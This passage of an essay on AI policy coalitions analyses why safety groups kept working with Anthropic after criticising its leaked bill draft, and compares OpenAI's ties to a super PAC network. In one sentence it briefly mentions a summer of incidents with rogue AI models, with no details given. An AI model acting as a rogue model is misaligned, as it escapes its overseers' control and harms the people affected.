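Anthropic's critics severely criticized the draft, but they mainly asked the company to write a better bill. There is no public sign that Encode or other groups withdrew from joint work with Anthropic. In Massachusetts, Encode and Anthropic had both supported the proposal that legislators were still negotiating in December.

The staying condition explains this if applied to each bill separately. Suppose the Massachusetts law is worth 100 to a safety group, and breaking publicly with Anthropic, the only large developer that supports it, would reduce its chance of passing by 8 percentage points. Staying is then worth 8. If the harm from the embarrassment of associating with Anthropic is 3, the group should stay. In Congress, the same group can oppose Anthropic's draft as strongly as it likes, because it thinks the draft would do harm and has never joined a coalition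 to pass it. The tobacco campaigners similarly supported a bill with Philip Morris while testifying against the company in court.

Groups that depend on Anthropic's money, by contrast, have a financial reason to stay allied with the company even if their leaders have lost all trust in it. Public First Action would find it hard to replace Anthropic's $20 million, so its staying would be weak evidence that it shares Anthropic's beliefs.

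Individual believers may find it easier to leave than campaign groups do. On 8 October, a week before the leak, Transformer published advice from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies. An engineer who leaves can usually find another job, but a campaign group cannot find another frontier developer that supports the Massachusetts proposal.

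Anthropic had reason to keep the groups on its side too. If Amodei is right that people choose the company because of its responsible practices, it could lose recruits as well as goodwill in a public quarrel with safety advocates. This may be why Cimino offered a revision so quickly. By 20 October, the lab long seen as the one promoting safety was on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Its allies had obtained a concession simply by complaining, which they could not have done if Anthropic did not care what they thought.

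Shared beliefs seem to have made the complaints about Anthropic's draft louder. The draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI in similar ways, but ARI responded to the Act with a list of changes, while the draft provoked anger. The two texts were not equally good, and Hashim adds that the need for strong rules had become more obvious between July and October, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI models. But much of the criticism was about Anthropic itself. Hashim judged the draft against the company's claim to put safety first, a standard nobody had expected the two House members behind the FRONTIER Act to meet. Mowshowitz objected as much to the decision to circulate the bill as to its wording.

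Hashim also praised parts of the draft and had some hope that it would improve, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that Cimino's answer on preemption was better than a defence of the original text. Critics explained to Anthropic, clause by clause, what a good bill would contain, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the company was only a bootlegger.

OpenAI's employees felt a comparable sense of betrayal over Leading the Future. The network's backers showed no public anger when OpenAI distanced itself from it, perhaps because they had never claimed to share more than an interest in light national rules. Andreessen Horowitz could lose OpenAI's public goodwill and still have the Brockmans' $25 million. Employees who had joined OpenAI because they believed in its mission had nothing similar to offset their loss, and some had begun to fund the other side's campaigns.
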